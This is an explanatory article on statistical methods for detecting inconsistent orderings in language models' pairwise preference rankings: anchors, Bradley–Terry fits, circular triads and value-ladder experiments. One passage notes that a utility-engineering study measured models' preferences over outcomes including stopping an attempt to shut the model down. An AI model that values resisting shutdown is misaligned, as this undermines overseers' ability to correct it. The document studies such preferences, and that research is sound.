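# Anchor-order violations in language models' pairwise rankings

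## Pairwise rankings, anchors and three kinds of violation

A large language model can rank a set of items by choosing between two of them at a time. Researchers use such rankings to grade summaries and translations, to measure how negative a campaign advertisement is, and to study what a model appears to value. Some of the items may be anchors, whose places on the scale the tester fixes before the ranking starts. Anchors locate the other items on the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water locate temperatures on a thermometer. An anchor-order violation occurs when the model's choices contradict the anchors' fixed places. For instance, an item may beat a high anchor but lose to a low one, or rank below the anchor meant to mark the bottom.

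"Anchor-order violation" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The evidence comes mostly from research on transitivity (if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C), monotonicity (an option should not win less often as it gets better) and the choice of the baseline that other items are compared with.

### Ranking by forced choice

Asking a model to rate each item on a scale is simpler than asking it to compare pairs, but the ratings can bunch around a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models rated political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Comparing pairs produced better measurements than these raw ratings. Averaging the nine numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, worked better than either.

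In a forced choice, the model is given two options and told to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether models have coherent preferences. They described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the letter A or B as an answer. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* follows their approach to rank people, companies and countries by the preferences of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It has the model give a brief reason before the letter, and refusals count for neither option.

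Suppose a tester asks a model which of two things would be the greater loss, using pairs drawn from a rock, a houseplant, a dog and an oil painting. For the painting and the houseplant, the tester asks several times with the painting listed first and several times with it listed second. The painting's win rate against the houseplant is the share of all these answers in which the model picks the painting. If that share is above one half, the painting beats the houseplant.

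The number of repeats varies widely. Mazeika and colleagues sent most prompts ten times at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran ten trials in each order and pooled the twenty answers into one win rate. They used temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats itself, so their twenty answers carry less information about chance variation. The dashboard runs one trial per order.

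Testers use both orders because of position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. With only one order, a tester cannot tell a preference for the painting from a preference for whatever comes first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. In its model, the log-odds of picking the painting equal the preference plus the bias when the painting comes first, and the preference minus the bias when it comes second. The preference is therefore half the sum of the two log-odds, and the bias is half their difference.

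Suppose the model picks the painting 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so the preference is 0.90 and the bias is 1.30. Without the bias, the painting would win 71% of the time, but its win rate pooled over both orders is 65%. Pooling stops the bias from favouring either item but moves the win rate towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes the same compression in experiments where models chose between texts by people and texts by models.

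A win rate of one half is therefore ambiguous, because the model may be answering at random or answering A every time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering A as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it picked the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Forced choice also hides ties. A judge can win sixty comparisons in a hundred for one option whether it had a preference in every case or was indifferent in half of them, and Zhang and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers alone cannot distinguish the two.

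### From win rates to scores

To turn many win rates into one ranking, most testers fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item one score, s, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Suppose the rock has a score of −2, the houseplant 0, the painting 1 and the dog 2. The painting is one point above the houseplant, so it should win 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, of their comparisons. It should win 95% of comparisons with the rock, which is three points below it, and 27% with the dog, which is one point above it. Fitting works in reverse, with the software looking for the scores that make the observed wins most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the tester has to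 choose the scale's zero point.

In Thurstone's older model, each item's score varies around a mean, and the item with the higher sampled score wins. The probability of winning therefore follows a normal curve instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic one. Elo scores use the Bradley–Terry curve on a wider scale (one point of s is about 174 Elo points in the dashboard's conversion), but the original chess procedure updates them after each game, so the results depend on the order of the games.

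Giving each item a single score is a strong assumption. Four items make six pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model has to describe all six win rates with three free parameters. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors. The software may still return scores in such cases, and they may look normal.

### What anchors are for

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. Anchors also reduce the number of comparisons, because a new item needs to be compared only with the anchors.

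Educational testing uses the technique routinely. No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions*, a guide to grading pupils' work by comparison, defines anchors as scripts with fixed true scores. A script that earned 4.12 in one session keeps that score in the next, and the other scores shift to fit. The guide reports that the link between sessions is very stable if one script in five is an anchor. *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* (2022) describes how judges extended a primary-school writing scale upwards. They compared each of 32 secondary-school scripts with each of 82 primary-school scripts that already had scores, a total of 2,624 pairs.

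Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, do much the same with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 systems that translate between Japanese and English. The anchors' win rates range from roughly 2% to 96%, spaced about five points apart. The judge compares a new system's translations of 70 texts with each anchor's, which takes 1,400 judgements. Lin and Lensenmayer then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these judgements together with stored judgements of the anchors against one another. Adding other new systems doesn't change the result, whereas Elo-style ratings drift as systems enter the pool.

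Anchors can also set a scale's units. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits scores to experts' comparisons of paintings, with a penalty that pulls the anchors' scores towards the ratings they had received on a 1-to-5 scale. A baseline anchor, such as the rock or the option "do nothing", marks the bottom of the scale or its zero point.

"Anchor" has two other uses in this literature. In model leaderboards such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the anchor is the single fixed opponent that every other model faces. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice. A single anchor has no order to violate, though the ranking still depends on which model is chosen. In psychology, anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary first number on a later estimate, which is unrelated to the order of reference items. *Localizing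 Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that language models show this effect too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes mixed findings, with weaker anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations but persistent anchoring in stronger GPT models.

### Inverted anchors, crossings and unexpected placements

The rock is the low anchor (L), the houseplant is the middle anchor (M) and the dog is the high anchor (H). The painting is the new item (x). The invented win rates below show what each kind of violation would look like.

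| Pattern | x against L | x against M | x against H | H against M | What the answers contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 95% | 73% | 27% | 88% | Nothing |
| Inverted anchors | – | – | – | 30% | The tester's order of the anchors |
| Crossing, weak form | 95% | 60% | 75% | 88% | The Bradley–Terry model |
| Crossing, strong form | 95% | 30% | 70% | 88% | The model's own other answers |
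| Unexpected placement | 18% | 3% | under 1% | 88% | The tester's expectation about x |

Anchors are inverted when the model prefers the lower of two anchors in a direct comparison, such as the houseplant over the dog. The model's order then differs from the tester's, but it can still be consistent, with the houseplant first, then the dog, then the rock.

A crossing occurs when an item does better against a higher anchor than against a lower one. In the strong form, the item beats the higher anchor and loses to the lower one. For example, the painting beats the dog but loses to the houseplant, even though the dog beats the houseplant. These three results form a cycle, so no ranking can be consistent with all of them.

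The middle link, the dog beating the houseplant, has to come from the model. If the model prefers the houseplant to the dog, the ranking "houseplant, painting, dog" fits every answer, and the apparent contradiction is a case of inverted anchors. A tester who assumes the anchors' order without asking the model cannot tell a real contradiction from inverted anchors.

Ajayi and colleagues test for the same pattern but call it intransitivity. They build ladders of better and worse versions of one statement, and count a model's preferences as intransitive if it prefers A to B and an improved version, A+, to A, but prefers B to A+. If A and A+ are treated as the lower and higher anchors and B as the new item, this is a strong crossing.

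The weak form is milder evidence. In the table, the painting beats both the houseplant and the dog, but it beats the dog by more. "Painting, dog, houseplant, rock" is still a valid ranking. The result conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a higher-scoring opponent is always harder to beat. Thurstone's model, in the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit, lets some items' scores vary more than others', so it can produce a weak crossing even when the means follow that ranking. If the language model's valuation of the houseplant varies widely from one answer to the next, every win rate against the houseplant moves towards one half, including the painting's. This version still cannot produce a strong crossing, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

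A crossing can show up in the win rates against each anchor but not in the fitted score. For example, two paintings might be compared 20 times with each of three anchors, a rock, a houseplant and a dog, whose scores are fixed at −2, 0 and 2. The first painting wins 18 times against the rock, 10 against the houseplant and 2 against the dog, almost exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a score of 0. The second wins 2, 10 and 18 times, which fits the model very poorly. Both still receive a score of exactly 0, because with fixed anchors and equal numbers of trials the estimate depends only on the total number of wins, here 30 of 60.

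An unexpected placement is an item that ranks above the top anchor or below the baseline without contradicting the model's other choices. Suppose the painting loses to the rock, the houseplant and the dog. The ranking "dog, houseplant, rock, painting" has no cycle, and a Bradley–Terry score of −3.5 for the painting reproduces the win rates in the table. The tester assumed that nothing could rank below a rock, but the model's choices only matched the tester's order for the three anchors, which doesn't determine where the painting belongs.

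All these definitions count a win rate above one half as a preference. Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), stated the matching form of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity: if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x should beat z at least half the time. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, objects that breaking this rule does not prove any preference intransitive, because the answers may come from a mixture of transitive rankings. A result such as 11 wins in 20 may also be luck, which significance tests can assess.

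### Consistency and accuracy

Tests of internal consistency compare a model's answers with each other, while tests of accuracy compare them with an outside standard. In work on human judgement, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond had earlier called these two tests coherence, which checks a judgement against standards of logic, and correspondence, which checks it against empirical facts (Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). If the model has accepted the anchors' order, a strong crossing is a failure of consistency. Inverted anchors and unexpected placements can at most be failures of accuracy, and only where an outside standard exists.

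Often there is no external record to check a model's ranking against. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses forced choices between every possible pair in four sets of items: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and the people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice. A tester can use a census to check whether a model has ranked two cities in the wrong order, but for jokes has to rely on people's judgments or on anchors whose order hardly anyone would dispute.

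A model can pass one test and do poorly on the other. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured both on models that are now old. When Mistral-7B compared summaries for coherence, 95% of the sampled five-item sets contained no cycle, against about 12% for a judge that tosses a coin for each pair. The same model agreed with human annotators on 64% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. As an extreme example, if the tester always lists items in alphabetical order, a judge that always picks the first option produces a ranking with no cycles without considering the items at all.

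An accurate judge can still produce cycles. Suppose a judge is right about each pair 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its answers about any three items form a cycle if it errs only on the comparison of the top item with the bottom one (8.1% of the time) or errs only on the other two comparisons (0.9%). About 9% of triples would then be cyclic, even though the judge's underlying order is correct and most of its answers match it.

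## How to find a violation and test it against chance

A tester who finds a violation has to work out how easily chance could have produced it. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Compare every anchor with every other anchor, showing each pair in both orders. If the model prefers the lower of two anchors, use the model's order in the steps that follow.
2. Compare each item with every anchor, again in both orders.
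3. List the item's win rates from the lowest anchor to the highest.
4. Check that the win rates fall as the anchors rise. Any rise is a crossing.
5. Count the inverted anchors and the cycles.
6. Test each one against chance.
7. Correct for the number of tests.

The procedure needs more than one anchor, because a test based on how badly scores fit the data detects nothing if every item is compared only with the same anchor. This follows from a result proved in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026).

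### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 20 trials per pair at temperature 1, asking a model which of two things would be the greater loss. The dog (H) beats the houseplant (M) 19 times and the rock (L) 20 times, and the houseplant beats the rock 20 times, so the model's choices match the anchors' order. The painting (x) beats the rock 18 times (90%), the houseplant 9 times (45%) and the dog 13 times (65%). Its win rate should fall as the anchors get higher, but it rises from the houseplant to the dog. This is a strong crossing because the painting beats the dog, the dog beats the houseplant and the houseplant beats the painting.

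The gap between the painting's win rates against the dog and the houseplant is 0.20. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.15

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.3. If the painting's true win rates against the dog and the houseplant were equal, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about 10% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result. With 200 trials per pair and the same observed win rates, the standard error would fall to 0.05 and z would rise to 4.1, which chance would produce about once in 50,000 experiments.

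That establishes a crossing in the weak form. A cycle requires more, because all three win rates have to be on the right side of one half. The evidence for a cycle is therefore only as strong as the evidence for the least certain of the three, which here is the painting's loss to the houseplant. A fair coin gives 9 or fewer heads in 20 tosses 41% of the time, and 90 or fewer in 200 tosses 9% of the time, so even 200 trials would not be enough to show that the painting really loses. At a win rate of 45%, the tester would need nearly 300 trials to rule out an even contest at the usual 5% threshold.

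Failing to establish a cycle doesn't show that the model is transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that most existing tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and can provide evidence only against it. Biologists have tested honey bees and gray jays this way, pair by pair. Toyoda's null hypothesis is instead that transitivity fails somewhere. The test statistic measures how much worse the data fit the closest set of win rates that violates transitivity, and a value above 4.23 is evidence of transitivity at the 5% level.

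In the example, the statistic is zero because the observed win rates form a cycle. If the painting had instead beaten the dog only 7 times in 20, the results would follow the order "dog, houseplant, painting, rock", but the statistic would be only 1.8. With 200 trials at the same rates, it would be about 18. So 20 trials per pair can be too few to establish either a cycle or its absence.

### Correcting for many tests

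Three anchors form three pairs, and an item's win rate could rise across any of them, so 100 items give 300 tests. If each item's true win rate were the same against all three anchors, a 5% threshold would produce about 15 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 300 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00017, or a z of about 3.6. The painting's crossing passes this threshold with 200 trials but not with 20. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to 183 tests of what influences models' choices between numbers, names and fictional cities.

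The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, and so misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ajayi and colleagues use in one of their tests, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if only chance were at work) from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares them with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05 in turn, and accepts every finding up to the last p-value that is at or below its threshold. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three findings and Bonferroni accepts two.

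A tester can use fewer trials by screening all the items with 20 trials per pair and then running 200 new trials on the suspicious ones. The final test should use only the new trials. The tester picked those items because their first results looked extreme, so including those results would exaggerate the violation.

### Why repeats at temperature 0 are not independent

The calculations above assume that the 20 trials are independent draws. They are not independent at temperature 0, because the model gives its most probable answer every time and the trials for each pair contain only two different questions, one for each order. Suppose the painting's true win rate is 51% against the dog and 49% against the houseplant, in either order. At temperature 0 the painting would beat the dog in all 20 trials and the houseplant in none. The formula would give a standard error of zero, and the crossing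 would look certain even though the model is close to indifferent.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks run several times. If every rerun gives identical results, the reruns add no evidence, but a test that counts them as independent can produce an arbitrarily small p-value with enough reruns.

In practice, answers at temperature 0 vary somewhat. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. Willison (2025) explains that the main cause is server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together. This variation is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the model prefers one option.

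One remedy is to sample at temperature 1. Another is to vary the wording of the question, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does with four prompts for every pair. Blumer and colleagues use 50 wordings in both orders, but count each pair only once in their significance tests, even though it may represent 100 comparisons.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* averages the repeats of each question and then applies a permutation test, which a tester can adapt to crossings. For each wording, the tester takes the painting's win rate against the dog and subtracts its win rate against the houseplant. If there is no real difference, each gap is as likely to be negative as positive. The tester flips the signs of the gaps at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed average. Four wordings allow only 16 sign patterns,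 so the p-value can't fall below 1/16, and the tester needs at least five wordings to reach the 5% threshold.

### How a fitted ranking hides a cycle

Because a Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, the fitted ranking never contains a cycle, whatever the language model's choices were.

The fitting method shows where the information goes. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, sets out a common version. It works with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, and updates each item's strength π by the rule

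new π_i = w_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (π_i + π_j) ]

where w_i is the item's total number of wins and n_ij is the number of times it met opponent j. In the example, the dog has 46 wins, the painting 40, the houseplant 32 and the rock 2. If every strength starts at 1, the divisor is 30 for each item, and the first update gives 1.53, 1.33, 1.07 and 0.07. The software repeats the update until the strengths settle. As with fixed anchors, only the number of wins counts, not which opponents the item beat.

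With the houseplant's score set to zero, the final scores are 0.94 for the dog, 0.53 for the painting and −2.94 for the rock. A published ranking would read "dog, painting, houseplant, rock", but it would not show that the painting beat the dog and lost to the houseplant. The contradiction appears only in the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted win rates.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted | Residual (points) |
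|---|---|---|---|
| Dog over houseplant | 95% | 72% | +23 |
| Houseplant over painting | 55% | 37% | +18 |
| Painting over dog | 65% | 40% | +25 |
| Painting over rock | 90% | 97% | −7 |
| Houseplant over rock | 100% | 95% | +5 |
| Dog over rock | 100% | 98% | +2 |

The three largest residuals form a cycle, from dog to houseplant to painting and back to dog. In each pair, the winner did better than its score predicts.

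To test the overall fit, the tester divides each residual by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The total here is about 18. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the total would average 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time (roughly, since 20 trials are few for this approximation). Twenty trials are enough to reject the model, but too few to establish a crossing. A bad fit is a reason to look for cycles, but it doesn't prove that there are any. For example, if the painting's true win rate were 50% against both the dog and the houseplant, while the dog beat the houseplant 95% of the time, there would be no crossing. Yet no set of scores could fit those rates, because the painting would need the same score as both the dog and the houseplant, which would make the dog's win rate against the houseplant 50%.

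Residuals can reveal circular patterns that a count of cycles misses. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cycles among the 4,060 possible sets of three. Their residual test detected circularity 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classic test that counts cycles. The simulated outcomes were margins of victory, which contain more information than forced choices, so these rates may not apply to language models.

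*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instead fits the scores to one part of the data and uses them to predict the rest, then makes the same predictions from each pair's raw win rate. If the scores predict worse than the raw win rates, a single score per item probably leaves out something real.

### The share of non-transitive triads

A triad is any set of three items. The example has four, and only the one made up of the painting, the dog and the houseplant is circular, so the share is 25%. For large sets there is a shortcut, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, take from the statisticians Kendall and Smith. In every triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. A tester can therefore count the cycle-free triads by counting, for each item, the pairs of opponents it beats, and subtract that from the total:

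circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ_i s_i(s_i−1)/2

Here s_i is the number of opponents that item i beats. The dog, the houseplant and the painting beat two opponents each and the rock beats none, which gives 4 − 3 = 1.

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. Four items can form at most two circular triads, so the one here gives a coefficient of 0.5. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, and with many items its coefficient is close to zero.

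The tester can also estimate the share from incomplete data. If the tester asks about a random 40% of pairs, only 6.4% of triads have all three comparisons, but the share of circular ones among them is still an unbiased estimate.

Pokharel and colleagues found weak evidence that random error doesn't explain the circular triads in models' rankings. They had three small models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, and the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the lists grew. If items are equally spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, random errors mostly affect close neighbours, so the share should shrink with longer lists. However, the shorter lists were random samples from the same comparisons, and random sampling keeps the expected share constant whatever causes the circular triads.

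A low share doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. A judge that used a new random order on every run would never produce a cycle within a run. In the same experiments, the Llama model had the fewest circular triads on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs.

Some judges may also declare a tie, and a definition then has to cover more cases. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count a triad as non-transitive in two situations:

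- A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. (C may beat A or tie with it.)
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

Their Non-Transitivity Ratio is the share of sets of k items that contain at least one such triad. They report it for sets of four and five. Larger sets have more chances to contain a violation, so these numbers are not comparable with a share of triads.

If ties are included, items that are close together can produce violations. Suppose the painting lies between the houseplant and the dog. If the judge ties the painting with both but prefers the dog to the houseplant, that is a violation under this definition, even though the ranking "dog, painting, houseplant" describes the situation well. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties drove 85–90% of transitivity violations, so a high ratio may mainly mean that many items are close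 together.

### The minimum feedback arc set

The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of choices that a tester would have to reverse to remove every cycle. If each pair in the example counts as one choice, the set contains one choice. Reversing the houseplant's narrow win over the painting leaves the ranking "painting, dog, houseplant, rock".

That ranking contradicts 21 of the 120 individual answers, fewer than any other. The Bradley–Terry ranking, "dog, painting, houseplant, rock", contradicts 27, because it goes against the majority in two pairs instead of one. The two methods can disagree because Bradley–Terry scores depend on total wins, and the dog won more often overall. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a similar measure, the fewest changes needed to reach an order that allows ties.

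Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large sets, so Blumer and colleagues approximate it. When they decided each comparison by a vote across 50 wordings, the approximate minimum was 7% of the choices for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Results varied far more between individual wordings. For numbers, asking which one the model "would put first" gave 0.2%, while asking which it "personally fancied" gave a third.

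These percentages include position bias as well as cycles, because Blumer and colleagues count the two orders of a pair as separate choices. If the model picks the first option both times, any ranking contradicts one of the two answers. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, the worst possible result, even though it showed no preference among the items.

### Isotonic regression

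The other two measures treat small and large reversals alike if each pair counts once. Isotonic regression accounts for the size of a reversal. It finds the curve that never decreases and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed win rates.

An item's win rates should rise as its opponents get weaker, so the tester lists the rates from the highest anchor to the lowest. The painting's win rates are 65%, 45% and 90%. The method replaces neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order with their average. Here 65% and 45% both become 55%, and the fitted curve is 55%, 55%, 90%. In longer lists, averaging can create a new reversal, so the method repeats until none remain.

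The quality of the fit is usually given as R², the share of the variation in the win rates that the fitted curve accounts for. The squared differences from the curve add up to 0.020, and those from the overall mean to 0.102, so R² is 1 − 0.020/0.102, or about 0.80. The painting's R² is fairly high despite its strong crossing because the large difference between the rock and the other two anchors dominates the total variation. Adding more very weak anchors, which the painting beats easily, would raise R² further without removing the crossing. Ajayi and colleagues therefore use R² alongside strict monotonicity, which a curve fails if it dips even once.

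## Ladder experiments: does a better version of an option win more often?

Mazeika and colleagues call their research programme, which aims to measure and if necessary change what AI systems appear to value, utility engineering. They describe a model's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. They collected forced choices from 23 models between pairs of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. For each model, they fitted Thurstone scores to some of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in pairs left out of the fit.

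GPT-4o's scores predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated random chooser. Accuracy was higher in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triads in the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

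The basic result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved (grouped by religion, by nationality or by animal species) and government policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 fits and was never below 0.889. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting the quality of its work.

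Held-out accuracy is also a weak test of close comparisons. Most pairs drawn from 500 miscellaneous outcomes are far apart, so a rough ranking is enough to predict the model's choices between them. Ajayi and colleagues tested finer differences by making one outcome slightly better or worse and checking whether the model's choices between it and other outcomes shifted in the right direction.

### Building and auditing the ladders

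A value ladder is a set of versions of one option, ordered from worst to best by varying a single property. Ajayi and colleagues took their options from an earlier set of 510 outcomes by Mazeika's team. They dropped outcomes that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, and outcomes that vary only in amount, such as sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 screened the remaining 181 for a property that could vary by degrees. It then wrote three worse and three better versions of each suitable outcome, which produced 146 ladders with seven tiers each, from T1 (the worst) through T4 (the original) to T7 (the best). Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision.

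A second model, GPT-5.5, then audited the ladders in three ways:

- It compared every pair of tiers in both orders, 42 answers per ladder, and had to prefer the better tier at least 95% of the time. This left 123 ladders.
- It judged each of the six steps ten times, deciding whether the step changed only the intended property. A ladder failed if at least four steps looked clearly suspect, which left 124.
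- It sorted the seven shuffled tiers from worst to best and had to recover the exact order. This left 109.

All three tests were passed by 100 ladders, but the second test was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six steps that GPT-5.5 reliably judged to change nothing but the intended property. Another 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues kept them because they removed ladders only on strong evidence of a flaw. At least 91 of the final 100 therefore contain a step that may change something else as well.

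In the main experiment, each tier faced each of the same 30 alternatives 20 times. For each ladder and alternative, the win rates of the seven tiers form a curve, giving 3,000 curves per model configuration. A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if it never falls from one tier to the next.

### Results

The experiment covered 16 configurations, nine with reasoning switched off and seven with it on.

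| Measure | What it asks | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-ladder accuracy | Does the model prefer the better of two tiers when it sees both? | 97.3% | 90.8–99.4% |
| Strict monotonicity | What share of curves never fall? | 59.5% | 10.1–80.1% |
| Isotonic R² | How closely does a curve without reversals fit? | 0.932 | 0.853–0.965 |
| Trend test | What share of curves rise significantly overall? | 77.2% | 58.0–89.6% |
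| Predictive test | For what share of ladders does the tier help to predict new choices? | 95.1% | 85–99% |

The models almost always recognised the better version when shown two tiers side by side. When each tier was compared with an outside alternative, two in five curves dipped at least once. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the tiers but lack a consistent ranking, and that Mazeika's team overstated how coherent models are.

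The predictive test checks whether the tiers matter to the models' choices at all. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the tier–alternative pairs, using the tier number and the identity of the alternative to predict the choice. They scored it on the other 20% by AUC, the probability that the regression gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the tier numbers shuffled, it was 0.664, which is above 0.5 because some alternatives are easier to beat than others. The tiers clearly matter to the models' choices, but a ladder on which better versions won less often would also pass this test, because a regression can use a falling trend as well as a rising one.

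The gap between 92% held-out accuracy and 59.5% strict monotonicity is smaller than it looks, because a curve is strictly monotonic only if all six of its steps go the right way. If each step independently had a 92% chance of doing so, all six would go the right way 0.92⁶, or 61%, of the time. The two measures concern different comparisons, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, a model that gets about nine in ten steps right would score close to the average here, and whether that counts as coherent depends on the standard used.

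### Ten minutes of happiness or one alligator

Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ladder built on the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes". Every version lasts ten minutes, but the happiness grows stronger. In T1, the person feels faint contentment. T2 is slight pleasantness, T3 is mild, low-key happiness, T4 is the original sentence, and T5 is notably strong happiness. T6 equals the happiest moment of the person's life, and T7 exceeds it, with involuntary laughter, tears or an irrepressible smile. Each version is compared with the same alternative, saving one alligator from death.

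GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered 20 times per tier. The rate at which it chose happiness over the alligator should rise or stay level from T1 to T7. Instead, it fell from T3 (mild happiness) to T4 (ordinary happiness), and again from T6 (happiness equal to the greatest of the person's life) to T7 (the greatest happiness of the person's life).

Both falls may be related to the wording. T3 uses 22 words to describe a feeling "near the gentlest end" of happiness, while T4 is the original seven-word sentence. Moving from T3 to T4 therefore increases the happiness but also replaces a careful description with a bare statement. Every ladder whose original is a short sentence may have a similar break in the middle. T7 adds involuntary tears, which a reader could take as a sign of being overwhelmed. These explanations are guesses, but they show that the lenient audit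 matters because a model may be responding sensibly to an unintended change in the ladder.

### What a dip proves

Under strict monotonicity, a dip of one answer in twenty counts as a violation, just as a drop from 100% to zero does. With independent trials, chance alone would produce many small dips. If a model's true win rates are 50% at one tier and 55% at the next, 20 independent trials at each tier will put the observed rates in the wrong order about 32% of the time. If the true win rate rose by five points at each of six steps, from 35% to 65%, the observed curve would have at least one dip about 96% of the time, so a perfectly coherent model could fail on nearly every curve of this kind.

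The experiment ran at temperature 0, though, so sampling error of this kind cannot explain most of the failures. Without reasoning, the win rate is usually close to 0%, 50% or 100%, and a dip means that the most probable answer changed in at least one of the two orders. The dip doesn't show how much the probabilities changed, since a drop from 51% to 49% is enough to change the answer. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models commit decisively, with win rates near 0% or 100%, but at temperature 0 a nearly indifferent model would look just as decisive.

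The strict measure is too harsh on small dips, but the trend test is too lenient because the repeats make weak trends look significant. Suppose a model always picks the first option for tiers T1 to T6, giving a win rate of 50%, and picks the ladder version in both orders only at T7. If the 140 answers were independent, this trend would be significant (z ≈ 2.6). But the model answered only 14 different questions, and counting each one once gives z ≈ 0.8. The reported share of curves that rise significantly, 77.2%, is therefore probably too high.

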